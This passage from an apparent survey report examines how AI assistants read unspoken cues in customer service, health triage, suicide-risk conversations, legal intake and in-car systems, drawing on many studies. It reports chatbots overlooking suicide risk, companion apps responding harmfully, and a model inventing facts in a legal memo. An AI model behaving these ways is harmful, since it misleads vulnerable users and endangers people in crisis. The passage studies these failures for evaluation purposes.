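Air Canada argued that it couldn't be held liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers answered that the airline hadn't explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

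The tribunal ruled that Air Canada had negligently misrepresented its policy. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care but hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. The two flights would have cost C$979.48 with the bereavement fare, so the damages were the difference between that and what Moffatt had paid, C$650.88. Interest of C$36.14 and tribunal fees of C$125 brought the total to C$812.02.

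The small-claims decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and it predates assistants that can move money and change bookings, but its reasoning seems to extend to them. If an assistant detects that a caller is upset and promises to waive a fee, the company may have to honour the promise. That gives companies a financial reason to keep an assistant's expressions of sympathy separate from its statements about the rules.

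The case also shows that a customer's trust is poor evidence that a service deserves it. Rivers found it reasonable for Moffatt to trust the chatbot, but the chatbot was wrong. Warmth can make people more likely to accept such errors, as it did for the participants in *The Decision to Verify*. Satisfaction surveys miss these errors too, because a customer who has just received a kind but incorrect answer doesn't yet know to complain.

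Reading Moffatt's mood would have added little, because asking about bereavement fares already made the reason for the trip plain. Moffatt needed to know, before paying, that the airline wouldn't reduce the fare afterwards. Offering condolences before giving the same answer would have made the assistant more pleasant, but Moffatt would still have been C$650.88 out of pocket.

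## Unspoken signals in health conversations

Someone writes to a health chatbot late at night: "My ankle's still swollen from Saturday. Should I get it X-rayed? Not that it matters. Nothing does lately." The writer needs the same advice about the ankle as a cheerful person with the same injury. The last two sentences may only mean that the writer has had a bad week, but they may also be a sign of suicidal thoughts, and a good nurse would ask. As in customer service, the assistant has to keep a person's mood from distorting its advice, but here the mood may itself be a medical problem.

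Many people now bring such messages to a chatbot before they see a clinician. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a health professional. Triage means deciding how soon a patient needs care and what kind.

### Advice that changes with the tone

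In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way a patient writes changes the advice they get. They took 1,954 cases from four collections, including patients' questions on Reddit and messages to cancer doctors, and had GPT-4o rewrite them, aiming to leave the medical facts unchanged. Some rewrites swapped or removed the patient's gender. Others made the message more emotional or colloquial, or made it sound more uncertain with hedging and anxious wording. The originals and rewrites together made 6,232 scenarios.

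Each scenario came with three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed to see someone in person, and whether they needed a test, scan or referral. Ten physicians made 7,356 annotations. Three of them judged each original scenario, and their majority answer counted as correct. No physician saw two versions of the same scenario. Five language models answered the same questions.

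On the original messages, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. That small lead means little, because the physicians often disagreed with each other. If their score compares each of the three physicians with the majority, they split two to one on more than a quarter of the decisions (3 × 9.5%). Tone had a much larger effect. When the messages became more colourful, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, had the lowest accuracy on the originals but never lost more than 3.6 points.

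A drop like this could also mean that the rewriting changed the case. "My head is killing me" is a colourful way to describe an ordinary headache, but a sudden, very severe headache can be a sign of bleeding around the brain. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same after the rewrite.

| Who gave the advice | Average change in accuracy after a rewrite, in points |
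|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

The physicians' answers held steady in this check partly because the researchers had removed the cases where the physicians' majority answer changed. This selection doesn't explain the models' losses, two of which are large. But the figures average all the rewrites, including those that changed only gender, so they don't show how much of GPT-4o's 10.1-point loss would remain in this check. Part of that loss may also come from the mix of cases, because only two of the four collections had tone rewrites.

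All five models are now old, and current ones may be steadier. Real patients in distress may also write differently from GPT-4o's imitation of them.

Most of the models recommended unnecessary visits, tests and referrals more often than the physicians did, and the rewrites often made this worse. A patient who sounds upset could therefore get a scan that a calmer patient with the same symptoms would not.

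Other people's views of a patient's symptoms can also affect the advice. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In some versions of each case, the patient mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms. Where two neighbouring levels of urgency were both reasonable, this remark raised the share of changed answers from 3.3% to 13.3%. Of all 40 changes, 21 were towards less urgent care, so the remark made the advice less consistent but not clearly less cautious. It had no significant effect in clear-cut cases.

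### Hidden risk of suicide

An assistant that ignored tone would pass all these tests but miss the end of the ankle message. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) found in *Risk and Refusal* that noticing such a signal is not enough. They gave eight language models posts from three social media collections on suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Each model replied under four conditions: with the post alone, with labels describing its content, with a protocol that clinicians had helped to write, and with both the labels and the protocol. Another model then checked every reply for 29 faults in five groups: inattention, stigma, wrong information, uncritical agreement and overconfidence.

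When models were given only a Reddit post, 18% to 64% of their replies had at least one fault, depending on the model. The main fault was overlooking what the person had disclosed. Some models also refused to engage, but only a few did so often.

Labelling the risk made models more willing to reply but didn't reliably make the replies safer. On the Reddit posts, Llama-3.1-8B avoided engaging 12.9% of the time without labels and 1.2% with them, but the share of its replies with a fault rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. On posts from X, labels roughly halved Gemma-3-27B's inattention, but the share of its replies with wrong information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. Across the models, wrong information included pointing people to irrelevant or untrustworthy sources of help.

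The protocol worked much better. On its own, it significantly reduced the share of faulty replies in 22 of 24 comparisons (eight models on three collections). With the labels added, it did so in all 24, and only 1.9% to 3.3% of replies to the Reddit posts still had a fault. Of the five steps from noticing a problem to checking the result, a label helps mainly with the first, while the protocol also covers what to do next. It sets out three levels of concern:

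- In a crisis, the assistant puts immediate safety first and directs the person to crisis services and people they trust.
- At an elevated level, it acknowledges the distress, asks directly about safety and encourages the person to seek support.
- At the standard level, it listens and responds with sympathy, without escalating unnecessarily.

The same team wrote the protocol and adapted the list of faults, so some of the improvement may come from telling the models what the judge would look for. The posts were also easier to interpret than the ankle message. Many came from a forum for people with suicidal thoughts, where the danger is easy to see. Goel and colleagues caution that their data may not represent indirect expressions of distress.

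In longer conversations, the signs may come one at a time. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, had 43 therapists and trainees play fictional clients who revealed one risk factor per message, such as hopelessness or a recent loss. The open model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite the client to keep talking as these signs built up. Clinical guidelines recommend the opposite, because a person in danger may take withdrawal as rejection and stop looking for help.

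*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots that the public uses, including companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner. A language model played six people, from teenagers to an elderly widow, in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. The people had suicidal thoughts in half of the conversations and explicit suicide plans in the other half. GPT-5.4 counted harmful behaviours, such as playing down the danger or drawing the person away from human contact, and judged whether the chatbot had recognised the risk.

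| Chatbot | Conversations in which it fully recognised the risk | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI (three characters) and Replika | 44–58% | 77–93% |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 10% |

Among the four general-purpose chatbots, recognising the risk was only weakly correlated with fewer harmful replies (−0.165). Grok 4.3 usually recognised the risk but still responded harmfully many times, while Claude Sonnet 5 recognised it less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro but did less harm. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did something harmful at least once in nearly half of their conversations. The companion apps often listened without judging, at about 60% of the general-purpose chatbots' rate, but their rate of referral to crisis help was 5.4%, compared with 82.9% for the general-purpose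 chatbots.

These results depend on simulated users with Singaporean backgrounds and on a single model's judgement. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) examines how far this kind of test can be trusted. It validates VERA-MH, an automated evaluation in which one model plays the user and another judges the chatbot's replies. Six clinicians rated 90 of its conversations, with three rating each one. On a chance-corrected scale with a maximum of 1, the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, and the automated judge's agreement with their majority verdict was 0.81.

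The higher number doesn't show that the judge is better than a clinician, because a majority verdict is steadier than one person's opinion. When the researchers counted the judge as one more rater, overall agreement was 0.76, so the judge was about as consistent as another clinician would have been. It missed 15% to 23% of the behaviour that clinicians considered potentially very harmful, depending on the model used. It also seemed to agree with clinicians less when users disclosed less, though the samples were small.

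The simulated users were the weaker part of the test. Each had instructions to disclose little, a moderate amount or a lot, but the clinicians' ratings matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time, slightly better than guessing among the three. Because the test can't reliably produce a reticent user, it can't show much about how a chatbot handles one. All the authors work for Spring Health, a mental health company that also employed the clinicians, so an outside group should repeat the validation.

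The chatbot's most common serious failure was not asking whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was unsafe. By the automated judge's count, this happened in half of the conversations. Judd and colleagues cite evidence that asking about suicide in clinical settings doesn't cause suicidal thoughts and may even reduce them, though developers may worry that the question would plant the idea.

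A fixed safeguard isn't necessarily more dependable than the model's own judgement. ChatGPT Health has a banner that links to a crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested 16 versions of a case in which a patient had suicidal thoughts, and the banner appeared every time. When they added normal laboratory results to the same 16 versions, it never appeared, although the results made the patient no safer. Across their other cases, the banner appeared less reliably for some patients in more concrete danger than for one patient in less concrete danger.

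### What patients leave out

People also leave out physical symptoms, often without meaning to hide anything. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them to imagine having them at home. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

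| Stage | Share of cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The model receives the full description | 94.9% on average |
| The model talks with a participant | 66–73%, depending on the model |
| The participant gives a final answer | Below 34.5% |

About a quarter of the cases went wrong because the model didn't get the necessary information or misused it, and many more because the participant didn't take up what the model suggested. The control group did better than participants who used a model, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent their problem was.

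The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those participants mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. The other nine never did, although they had all the facts in the description. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be stress, which limited the answers they could get. One held information back on purpose to test the chatbot.

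Doctors interview patients rather than relying on them to volunteer what matters, and Bean and colleagues argue that a medical chatbot will need the same skill. A clinician who hears "really bad headache" knows to ask whether the pain came on suddenly. In their study, two participants described the same dangerous headache in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

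Asking more questions helps only if the model uses the answers. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, increasingly long portions of conversations between triage nurses and patients. The models' estimates of urgency depended mainly on the first four utterances, in which the patient explains why they have come. Removing parts of the later conversation barely affected accuracy, even though GPT-5.5 and Claude could list the later danger signs when asked.

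In a second test, models and clinicians could choose when to decide. Three emergency clinicians waited longer than most of the models. The clinicians' agreement with the correct urgency, again corrected for chance, was between 0.89 and 0.94, while the best model's was 0.295. Most of the conversations were simulated, but the clinicians and models judged the same ones. A nurse who waits gives up some speed for accuracy, as does a detector that waits for more evidence of frustration, but the models gained almost nothing from waiting.

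A chatbot may be more useful when a human interviews the patient afterwards. *More than Decision Support* (2026) followed patients through diaries and interviews, and some of them said a chatbot had helped them describe their symptoms precisely before an appointment. One had learned to mention what happened during flare-ups and which foods set them off. This suggests that people can learn to say more, though patients who keep a diary about chatbots may be more willing to learn than most.

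Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and newer models may ask better questions. The participants were also healthy people acting a part. Someone in real pain might report more, or might be too frightened to type clearly. Simulated patients can't show how real ones would behave. When a language model replaced the participants, it named relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, and its scores for each medical problem were unrelated to people's scores.

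### Missed danger and needless alarm

When a patient leaves something out, an assistant can wrongly reassure or alarm them. ChatGPT Health made both mistakes when Ramaswamy and colleagues gave it 60 written cases in 16 versions each. In 33 of its 64 answers to clear emergencies, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. In 83 of its 128 answers to problems that patients could monitor at home, it recommended more care than necessary, usually a routine appointment. It did recognise textbook emergencies, such as a stroke, every time.

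In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) object that the emergency figure is based on only four written cases, two about an asthma attack and two about a diabetic crisis. The test also made the chatbot choose one of four letters and didn't let it ask questions. The researchers gave the same four cases to six other models. In the original format, 17% of answers weren't urgent enough. That share rose to 50% when the models got a patient-style message and answered in free text, but was 21% when they got the same message and had to choose a letter.

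In every free-text failure, the chatbot still recommended same-day care, so the patient would have seen someone fairly soon. In 60% of the free-text answers, the next step depended on something the patient was to check or report, and a single-message test can't show what would have happened after the patient replied. Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health, so they haven't shown that it is safe. But the failure rate varied between 17% and 50% depending on the format, so it can't support a precise claim about how often chatbots miss emergencies.

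Two other studies compared several chatbots on more cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers questions about breathing problems, and *Large language models for late-life depression* covers depression in older people.

| Topic | Chatbot | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing problems | ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 5.3% |
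| Breathing problems | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| Breathing problems | Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 7.3% |
| Depression in older people | ChatGPT | 10.0% | 7.8% |
| Depression in older people | Gemini | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| Depression in older people | Doubao | 22.2% | 11.1% |

In both studies, the chatbot that missed the least danger also raised the fewest needless alarms, so a better model can reduce both mistakes at once. But the rates were higher where mistakes matter most. In the 50 high-risk answers about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 wasn't urgent enough in four and Grok 4.1 in eleven.

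Developers still have to decide how cautious to make any one model. In an example with invented figures, 10,000 people write to a health assistant, and 100 of them have an emergency. A cautious version sends 95 of the 100 to hospital, along with 20% of everyone else (1,980 people). A less cautious version sends 80 of the 100 and 5% of the others (495 people). The cautious version catches 15 more emergencies but causes 1,485 more needless trips, or 99 for each additional emergency caught.

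Sending everyone to the hospital is the better choice if missing an emergency is more than 99 times as bad as a needless trip. That seems clearly true for a child who can't breathe. But if all 1,485 people who make needless trips arrive at the same few hospitals, seriously ill patients will wait longer, which can put them in danger.

A developer may try to avoid the choice by having the assistant recommend a professional every time. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of 41 models on mental health questions, found this advice in 95% of replies to patients and caregivers. The advice is often right, but when it appears in nearly every reply, patients can't tell from it whether their own case is urgent. *CARE-Bench* also warns that a reply can contain sound medical information but leave an ordinary reader unsure what to do now. A list of conditions for seeking help could have that effect, especially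 on someone who is frightened.

Clinicians generally treat missing a danger as a worse mistake than raising a false alarm. VERA-MH's rating guide, which draws on clinical guidelines and expert advice, describes a failure to recognise suicide risk as potentially very harmful, and a false alarm as less than ideal but unlikely to do direct harm. Ramaswamy and colleagues judge mistakes about emergencies the same way, and say that health chatbots should at least pass outside tests on emergencies before widespread release.

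Under the clinicians' guidelines that Judd and colleagues used, a reply to a person who may be suicidal should name the danger, show concern, encourage the person to reach out to others, give a specific crisis service and invite them to keep talking. VERA-MH also requires at least one clear, direct question about safety. Chatbots often give incomplete responses. In the study of depression in older people, ChatGPT gave a complete response in 12 of 30 crisis cases, Gemini in eight and Doubao in four.

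As with a customer who may be frustrated, asking is an easy way to avoid needless alarm. An assistant that got the ankle message could say that "nothing matters" sounds worrying and ask whether the writer has been having thoughts of suicide. If the writer says yes, the assistant can leave the ankle until later. If the writer says no, the assistant can stay open to talking about the bad week, then ask whether the writer can put weight on the foot and give the same advice anyone else would get.

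## Unspoken signals in legal help

People who need legal help usually begin with an intake interview, in which a legal-aid office or referral service finds out what the problem is and whether it can take the case. The interviewer asks about income and deadlines and checks that the office doesn't already represent the other side, but most of the work is listening to the person's story and finding the facts that matter legally.

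Interviewers generally start with open questions. *RPS* (2026), a study of how models can draw information out of people, instructs a model playing a lawyer to ask "how" and "what" and to avoid questions that presuppose an answer. Such questions are easy to ask by mistake. Stanford Law School describes an intake tool for legal-aid groups in Missouri that might respond to "I got kicked out of my house" by asking whether the landlord gave formal notice or went to court. That question assumes there is a landlord, but a partner or parent may have thrown the person out.

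### Why people leave out what matters

Many people who seek legal help don't know which facts are relevant. Steenhuis and Harvey (2026), in *On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions*, recall that one of them, as a new attorney, interviewed a woman who swore that a voodoo doll was harming her. The attorney asked more questions, learned that a housemate was threatening the woman with violence, and helped her get a restraining order.

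In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much legal training helps people describe a case. Eight law students and eight other students read about a real case for two minutes, then described it from memory as if asking for legal help. The law students included 86.6% of the key details and the others 68.1%, in messages of similar length. The sample was very small, but none of the participants had anything to hide, so the gap probably reflects knowledge.

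Real clients may also withhold information on purpose. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi et al., 2026) cites research on people who disclosed less, especially about abuse, because they were ashamed, afraid or worried that nobody would believe them. A specific question can help someone who doesn't know what is relevant, but a frightened person also needs a safe way to answer, an explanation of why the assistant is asking, and the freedom to skip the question.

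### A tenant who wants to leave

Suppose a tenant writes to a legal-aid assistant: "How do I get out of my lease early? It's in both our names. It has to be done before my partner's back on the 20th, and please don't phone."

The literal answer is to look for a clause that allows early departure, ask the landlord to end the lease by agreement, or find a replacement tenant. Ending a joint lease early by agreement normally requires both signatures, so even if this advice is correct, it could put the tenant in danger by leading them to ask their partner to sign.

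A trained interviewer would first ask the tenant whether it is safe to write and how to get in touch. The interviewer could then ask an open question, such as "What's happening that makes the 20th important?" If the reply is vague, the interviewer could explain that the next answer may change the tenant's options, then ask whether the partner has ever hurt, threatened or frightened them. Many US states let tenants who have suffered domestic violence end a lease early, usually with written notice and proof, so the answer affects the tenant's legal options as well as their safety.

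An assistant that guesses nothing is wrong risks prompting the landlord to write to both tenants, while one that guesses abuse risks explaining protective orders on a screen the partner can see. There may be no abuse, since the couple could be separating and the tenant may just want to avoid an argument.

A guess does more damage once it is in the file. If the assistant writes "victim of domestic violence", the next worker will probably think the tenant reported it. The phrase could end up in a court application, where the partner's lawyer could ask why the tenant never said so. The file should contain the tenant's own words, a separate note such as "may be afraid of partner, not confirmed", and a list of questions nobody has asked yet.

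### Early work on drawing out intentions

Goodson and Lu (2023), in *Intention and Context Elicitation with Large Language Models*, built an early intake assistant that asked questions before answering. One part looked for the client's underlying aim. For example, a person who asks about a particular visa may want to work near a partner in the United States, and another visa might suit them better. A second part collected the facts of the case, and the assistant used the aim and the facts to answer the original question. Goodson and Lu demonstrated the assistant on a tenancy question but had only qualitative results.

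They considered letting the model decide whether it needed to ask anything, but expected it to be overconfident and recommended asking every client. *LexPilot* suggests they were right to worry. Three advanced models given accounts with decisive facts missing told the user so only 4.2% to 7.3% of the time, and went straight to predicting the verdict 34% to 41% of the time.

*Getting in the Door* (2024), another early study, tested whether eight models could apply an office's rules about which cases to accept. The best model reached an F1 score of 0.82.

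### Whether the questions help

*LexPilot* also tested whether asking questions improves the answer. Its 432 cases come from Chinese civil judgments, so the real verdict is known. For each case, the researchers prepared one consultation with all the important facts and another without the decisive ones. One model played the client, and another predicted whether the court had supported, partly supported or dismissed each claim. The score is a form of kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, with a larger penalty for confusing "supported" with "dismissed".

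| What the model had to go on | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete account, no questions | 0.431 | 0.428 | 0.357 |
| Questions that missed the decisive facts | 0.386 | 0.373 | 0.303 |
| Up to three rounds of its own questions | 0.518 | 0.479 | 0.428 |
| Questions that drew out the decisive facts | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.488 |
| Complete account | 0.646 | 0.623 | 0.592 |

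When the models asked their own questions, they closed between a quarter and two-fifths of the gap between an incomplete account and a complete one. Asking about the wrong things was worse than asking nothing, perhaps because a longer conversation made the account look complete when it wasn't. The simulated clients cooperated fully, so real clients who were frightened or ashamed would probably reveal less.

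Steenhuis and Harvey tested a tool that the Oregon State Bar uses to match people's descriptions of their problems to a type of lawyer. They wrote 200 scenarios, each with an opening message and a hidden fact that should change the match. If the hidden fact was a relevant answer to a question the tool asked, the tool received the fact and tried again.

| What the hidden fact would settle | Fact drawn out | Right category afterwards |
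|---|---|---|
| Whether the client is the tenant or the landlord | 19 of 20 | 18 |
| Whether an injury happened at work | 19 of 20 | 5 |
| Whether the matter is criminal or needs a restraining order | 19 of 20 | 3 |
| Whether there is domestic violence | 2 of 20 | 2 |
| All ten distinctions | 138 of 200 | 90 |

The tool asked a good question in the workplace injury scenarios but mostly failed to use the answer, much like the triage models that stuck to a patient's first complaint. It hardly ever asked such a question in the domestic violence scenarios. In one of these, which is close to the tenant's situation, the client wants to separate from a partner after "a lot of disagreements", and the hidden fact is that the partner has cut off the client's access to their bank account.

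Steenhuis and Harvey note that experts recommend screening for domestic violence in every family-law intake, and they are considering adding such questions. But screening only in family law would miss the tenant, whose message about a lease would go to housing. An office could ask everyone about safety, or train the assistant to ask when it sees cues such as "please don't phone". Asking everyone avoids relying on the assistant's judgement, but questions about trauma can distress people. Steenhuis and Harvey cite one work suggesting that this effect is usually slight.

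Better questions don't have to cost much. After the researchers rewrote the cheap models' instructions, an automated judge gave the models higher scores, but an experienced attorney slightly preferred the earlier questions and disliked most of the questions in both sets. The Bar's staff were much happier after the researchers switched to GPT-5, at a projected cost of about $300 a year.

### Quiet clients

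*DLawBench* used 461 cases from Chinese and US courts and varied how clients behaved while keeping the facts the same. In each case, a model interviewed a simulated client for up to ten turns and then wrote a legal memo. The client was cooperative, dependent (anxious and deferential), withdrawn (evasive and brief) or adversarial. Other models compared the memo with the court record, which the interviewer never saw.

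GPT-5.5 did best of the 26 models. Its memos covered 84% of the facts, but it asked only 58% of the questions that legal experts had listed as necessary, and it scored 0.562 out of 1 for legal reasoning. The models did worse with dependent and withdrawn clients than with cooperative ones, while adversarial clients made much less difference. An assistant that copes with angry clients may therefore still fail clients who say little.

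When a client left out facts, a model sometimes invented them. In one case, a withdrawn client complained about an online post that accused the family of abusing a child. The client wouldn't say clearly whether the child's photo was masked or what the authorities had found. In its memo, Kimi K2.6 stated that the photo showed the child's face and treated the accusation as false. This is the same error as writing "victim of domestic violence" in the tenant's file, except that here the guesses favoured the client.

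None of these tests had an assistant interview real clients and follow their cases. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) report that about three-quarters of civil cases in US state courts involve at least one person without a lawyer. They argue that most legal benchmarks provide little evidence about helping such people, because lawyers have already sorted the facts in the questions. Stanford Law School (2026) reported that none of the legal-help tools its student teams had built with legal organisations was ready for wide release that summer.

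### Whether the client's manner changes the law they hear

A tenant who writes angrily or in dialect should get the same legal information as anyone else with the same facts. There is little direct evidence on whether they do.

The closest study on this topic is *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), which included 100 legal questions and compared models' answers to users from different groups. The answers depended partly on how users wrote. But the study concerned users' identity, not their mood, and it predates current models.

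Lou and Shin added typing errors or irrelevant sentences to 100 multiple-choice questions from law exams. Accuracy generally fell, but they tested only three small, old models and caution against firm conclusions. The questions with typing errors were also messier than most people's messages, with errors in at least one in four words.

A client's stated wish may matter more than tone. In one *DLawBench* case, a client insisted that an employer owed a bonus. Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95% of the facts and invented nothing, but it based its memo on the client's theory without first establishing that any contract or policy promised the bonus. The test didn't include a version where the client held a different theory, so it can't show that the client's insistence caused the mistake.

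It is hard to change only the tone of a question. *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (2025) used 52 general questions, each in neutral, positive and negative wording. In one example, about whether justice is harsher for minorities, the positive version begins "Isn't it obvious that" and the negative one "It's dubious to say that". These express opposite opinions, so if the answers differ, the model might be responding to the opinion rather than the tone.

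A paired test for legal help could work like the kettle shop's. Testers would write each question in a calm and a distressed version, in two dialects, and with and without a stated wish such as "Just tell me I can stop paying rent". Lawyers would first check that the legal facts were the same in every version, since distress can be evidence of a relevant fact, such as fear of violence. Testers should separately score the cases where a personal detail does matter. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) did this with demographic information.

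The testers would then compare specific points in the answers, such as the notice period, the deadline and the cost of leaving. A different notice period would count as a failure, but an extra question about safety wouldn't. The testers would also need to run the calm version twice as a baseline. If the two calm runs disagreed on 8 questions in 100, and a calm and a distressed run disagreed on 20, tone would account for roughly 12 of those 20 disagreements.

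### What an assistant may infer and do

Legal information is what the law says in general, and legal advice applies it to one person's situation. For example, "Some states let tenants who have suffered abuse end a lease early" is information, while "You qualify, so send this notice by Friday" is advice. In the United States, giving legal advice without a licence can count as unauthorised practice of law, though the rules vary by state. In England and Wales, anyone may give most kinds of legal advice.

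The more an intake assistant learns about the tenant, the more useful its answer becomes, but the closer it gets to legal advice. Goodson and Lu recommend that lawyers review the answers, which may ease this problem. They also recommend that clients know about the AI and consent to its use. The Oregon tool avoids much of the problem by choosing only a type of lawyer. Every screen also shows a phone number.

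Even a referral tool has to be careful about turning people away. One test message came from someone who wanted their mother's ex-husband out of her house. The Bar's staff doubted that the writer had any legal right to remove him, but Steenhuis and Harvey thought rejecting the message automatically might be unethical. They also worried that a filter for violent language would block people reporting abuse, as well as aggressors, who are also entitled to hire a lawyer.

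Confidentiality limits what the assistant does with an inference. What a person tells a law office at intake is normally confidential, but a conversation with a general chatbot may not be. The assistant should explain this before asking about violence. European data protection law also requires intake questions to be relevant and limited to what the office needs. The assistant may ask about the partner because the answer could change the tenant's rights, but it has no reason to keep a running record of the tenant's mood.

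The assistant should protect a suspicion of abuse as carefully as a confirmed fact. It shouldn't mention the suspicion to the landlord or pass it to a shelter without the tenant's consent, unless the law requires a report. It also shouldn't send a summary to an email account that the tenant's partner might read.

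## Reading drivers, passengers and people on the road

In traffic, software has very little time to act on an unspoken signal and often can't ask what it meant. An in-car assistant judging the state of a driver can at least get an answer from them. A driverless car also has to judge people outside it, such as a pedestrian hesitating at the kerb, and most of them will never speak to it.

### The driver's mood and the car's voice

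Ihme, Unni and colleagues (2018) write in *Recognizing frustration of drivers from face video recordings and brain activation measurements* that frustration at the wheel can impair thinking and lead to aggressive behaviour. But Bond, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT on the Road*, cite research that found no consistent relationship between particular emotions and driving performance.

An early experiment suggested that the car's tone of voice might matter more than the driver's mood. Nass, Jonsson and colleagues (2005), in *Improving automotive safety by pairing driver emotion and car voice emotion*, showed 40 people either happy or upsetting video clips and then put them in a driving simulator. A recorded voice made 36 remarks during the drive, such as "How do you think that the car is performing?" The voice sounded energetic for half of each group and subdued for the other half. Drivers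 had fewer accidents when the voice matched their mood.

*Matching In-Car Voice with Driver State* (Jonsson, Nass and colleagues, 2005), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that drivers had less than half as many accidents when the car's voice matched their mood. The simulator was a PlayStation 2 racing game, and only about ten people drove with each combination of mood and voice. The published statistic for accidents corresponds to a p-value of almost exactly 0.05, so chance alone would produce a result this strong about one time in 20. Drivers with a matching voice also tended to react faster to the sound of a horn, but not by a statistically significant amount.

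The researchers in this experiment had created the moods themselves, so the car didn't detect anything. Their questionnaire also measured fear, sadness and guilt, among other feelings, but not frustration or anger. Jonsson and colleagues concluded that a car's voice should adapt to the driver, though they warned that a voice that changed too quickly would seem manic.

Detecting a real driver's frustration is harder than creating a mood with videos. *Driver Frustration Detection from Audio and Video in the Wild* (Abdić, Fridman and colleagues, 2016) studied 20 drivers using voice-controlled navigation. The researchers filmed each driver's face while the system was talking and recorded the driver's spoken replies. When tested on drivers it had not been trained on, their software correctly classified 77.4% of single audio clips and 81.2% of single video clips. Combining nine clips raised accuracy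 to 88.5%, but by then the driver had been struggling with the system for some time.

A driver's face can be misleading. Abdić and colleagues show two drivers side by side and ask which one is frustrated. The one who looks more frustrated rated their frustration at 1 out of 10, and the other rated theirs at 9. Even a smile is therefore weak evidence that a driver is content, though one pair of drivers can't show how often frustrated people smile.

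### A car that holds a conversation

Bond and colleagues tested a modern version of the talking car. Forty people, with an average age of 24, each drove three 15-minute routes in a moving simulator. Every route had four unpleasant events, such as a child running into the road or a driver honking from behind. One route had no assistant. On another, a scripted assistant made a sympathetic remark after each event. On the third, an assistant based on ChatGPT made the same remarks but would also talk about anything once the driver said "Hey, CARA".

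| | No assistant | Scripted | ChatGPT-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in forward acceleration | 4.30 | 4.13 | 3.66 |
| Variation in sideways acceleration | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Variation in lane position | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Negative mood afterwards | 19.6 | 19.7 | 19.6 |
| Drivers who liked it best (of 39) | 12 | 2 | 25 |

People drove most steadily with the ChatGPT-based assistant. Sympathy can't explain its advantage over the scripted assistant, because both made the same sympathetic remarks. A human operator triggered those remarks, so the experiment doesn't show that the assistant could tell when a driver was upset. The remarks didn't measurably improve anyone's mood.

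Steady driving isn't necessarily safe. Someone who brakes too gently for a child in the road would also show little variation in acceleration, and the study doesn't report collisions or reaction times. The assistant didn't adequately handle about 35% of requests, partly because it couldn't see the road. One driver, for example, asked it "why is he honking behind?"

### Warnings written for the moment

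A car that can see both the driver and the road could offer more specific help. Inoshita (2026), in *Safety-Aware Evaluation of LLM-Generated Driver Intervention Messages through Multi-Task Risk Fusion*, tested a system that gives a language model four pieces of information: the driver's emotion, the driver's behaviour, the traffic and the car's movement. Each has a risk score between 0 and 1, which the system multiplies by its confidence in what it has recognised. It then combines the results:

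risk = 0.35 × emotion + 0.25 × behaviour + 0.20 × traffic + 0.20 × movement.

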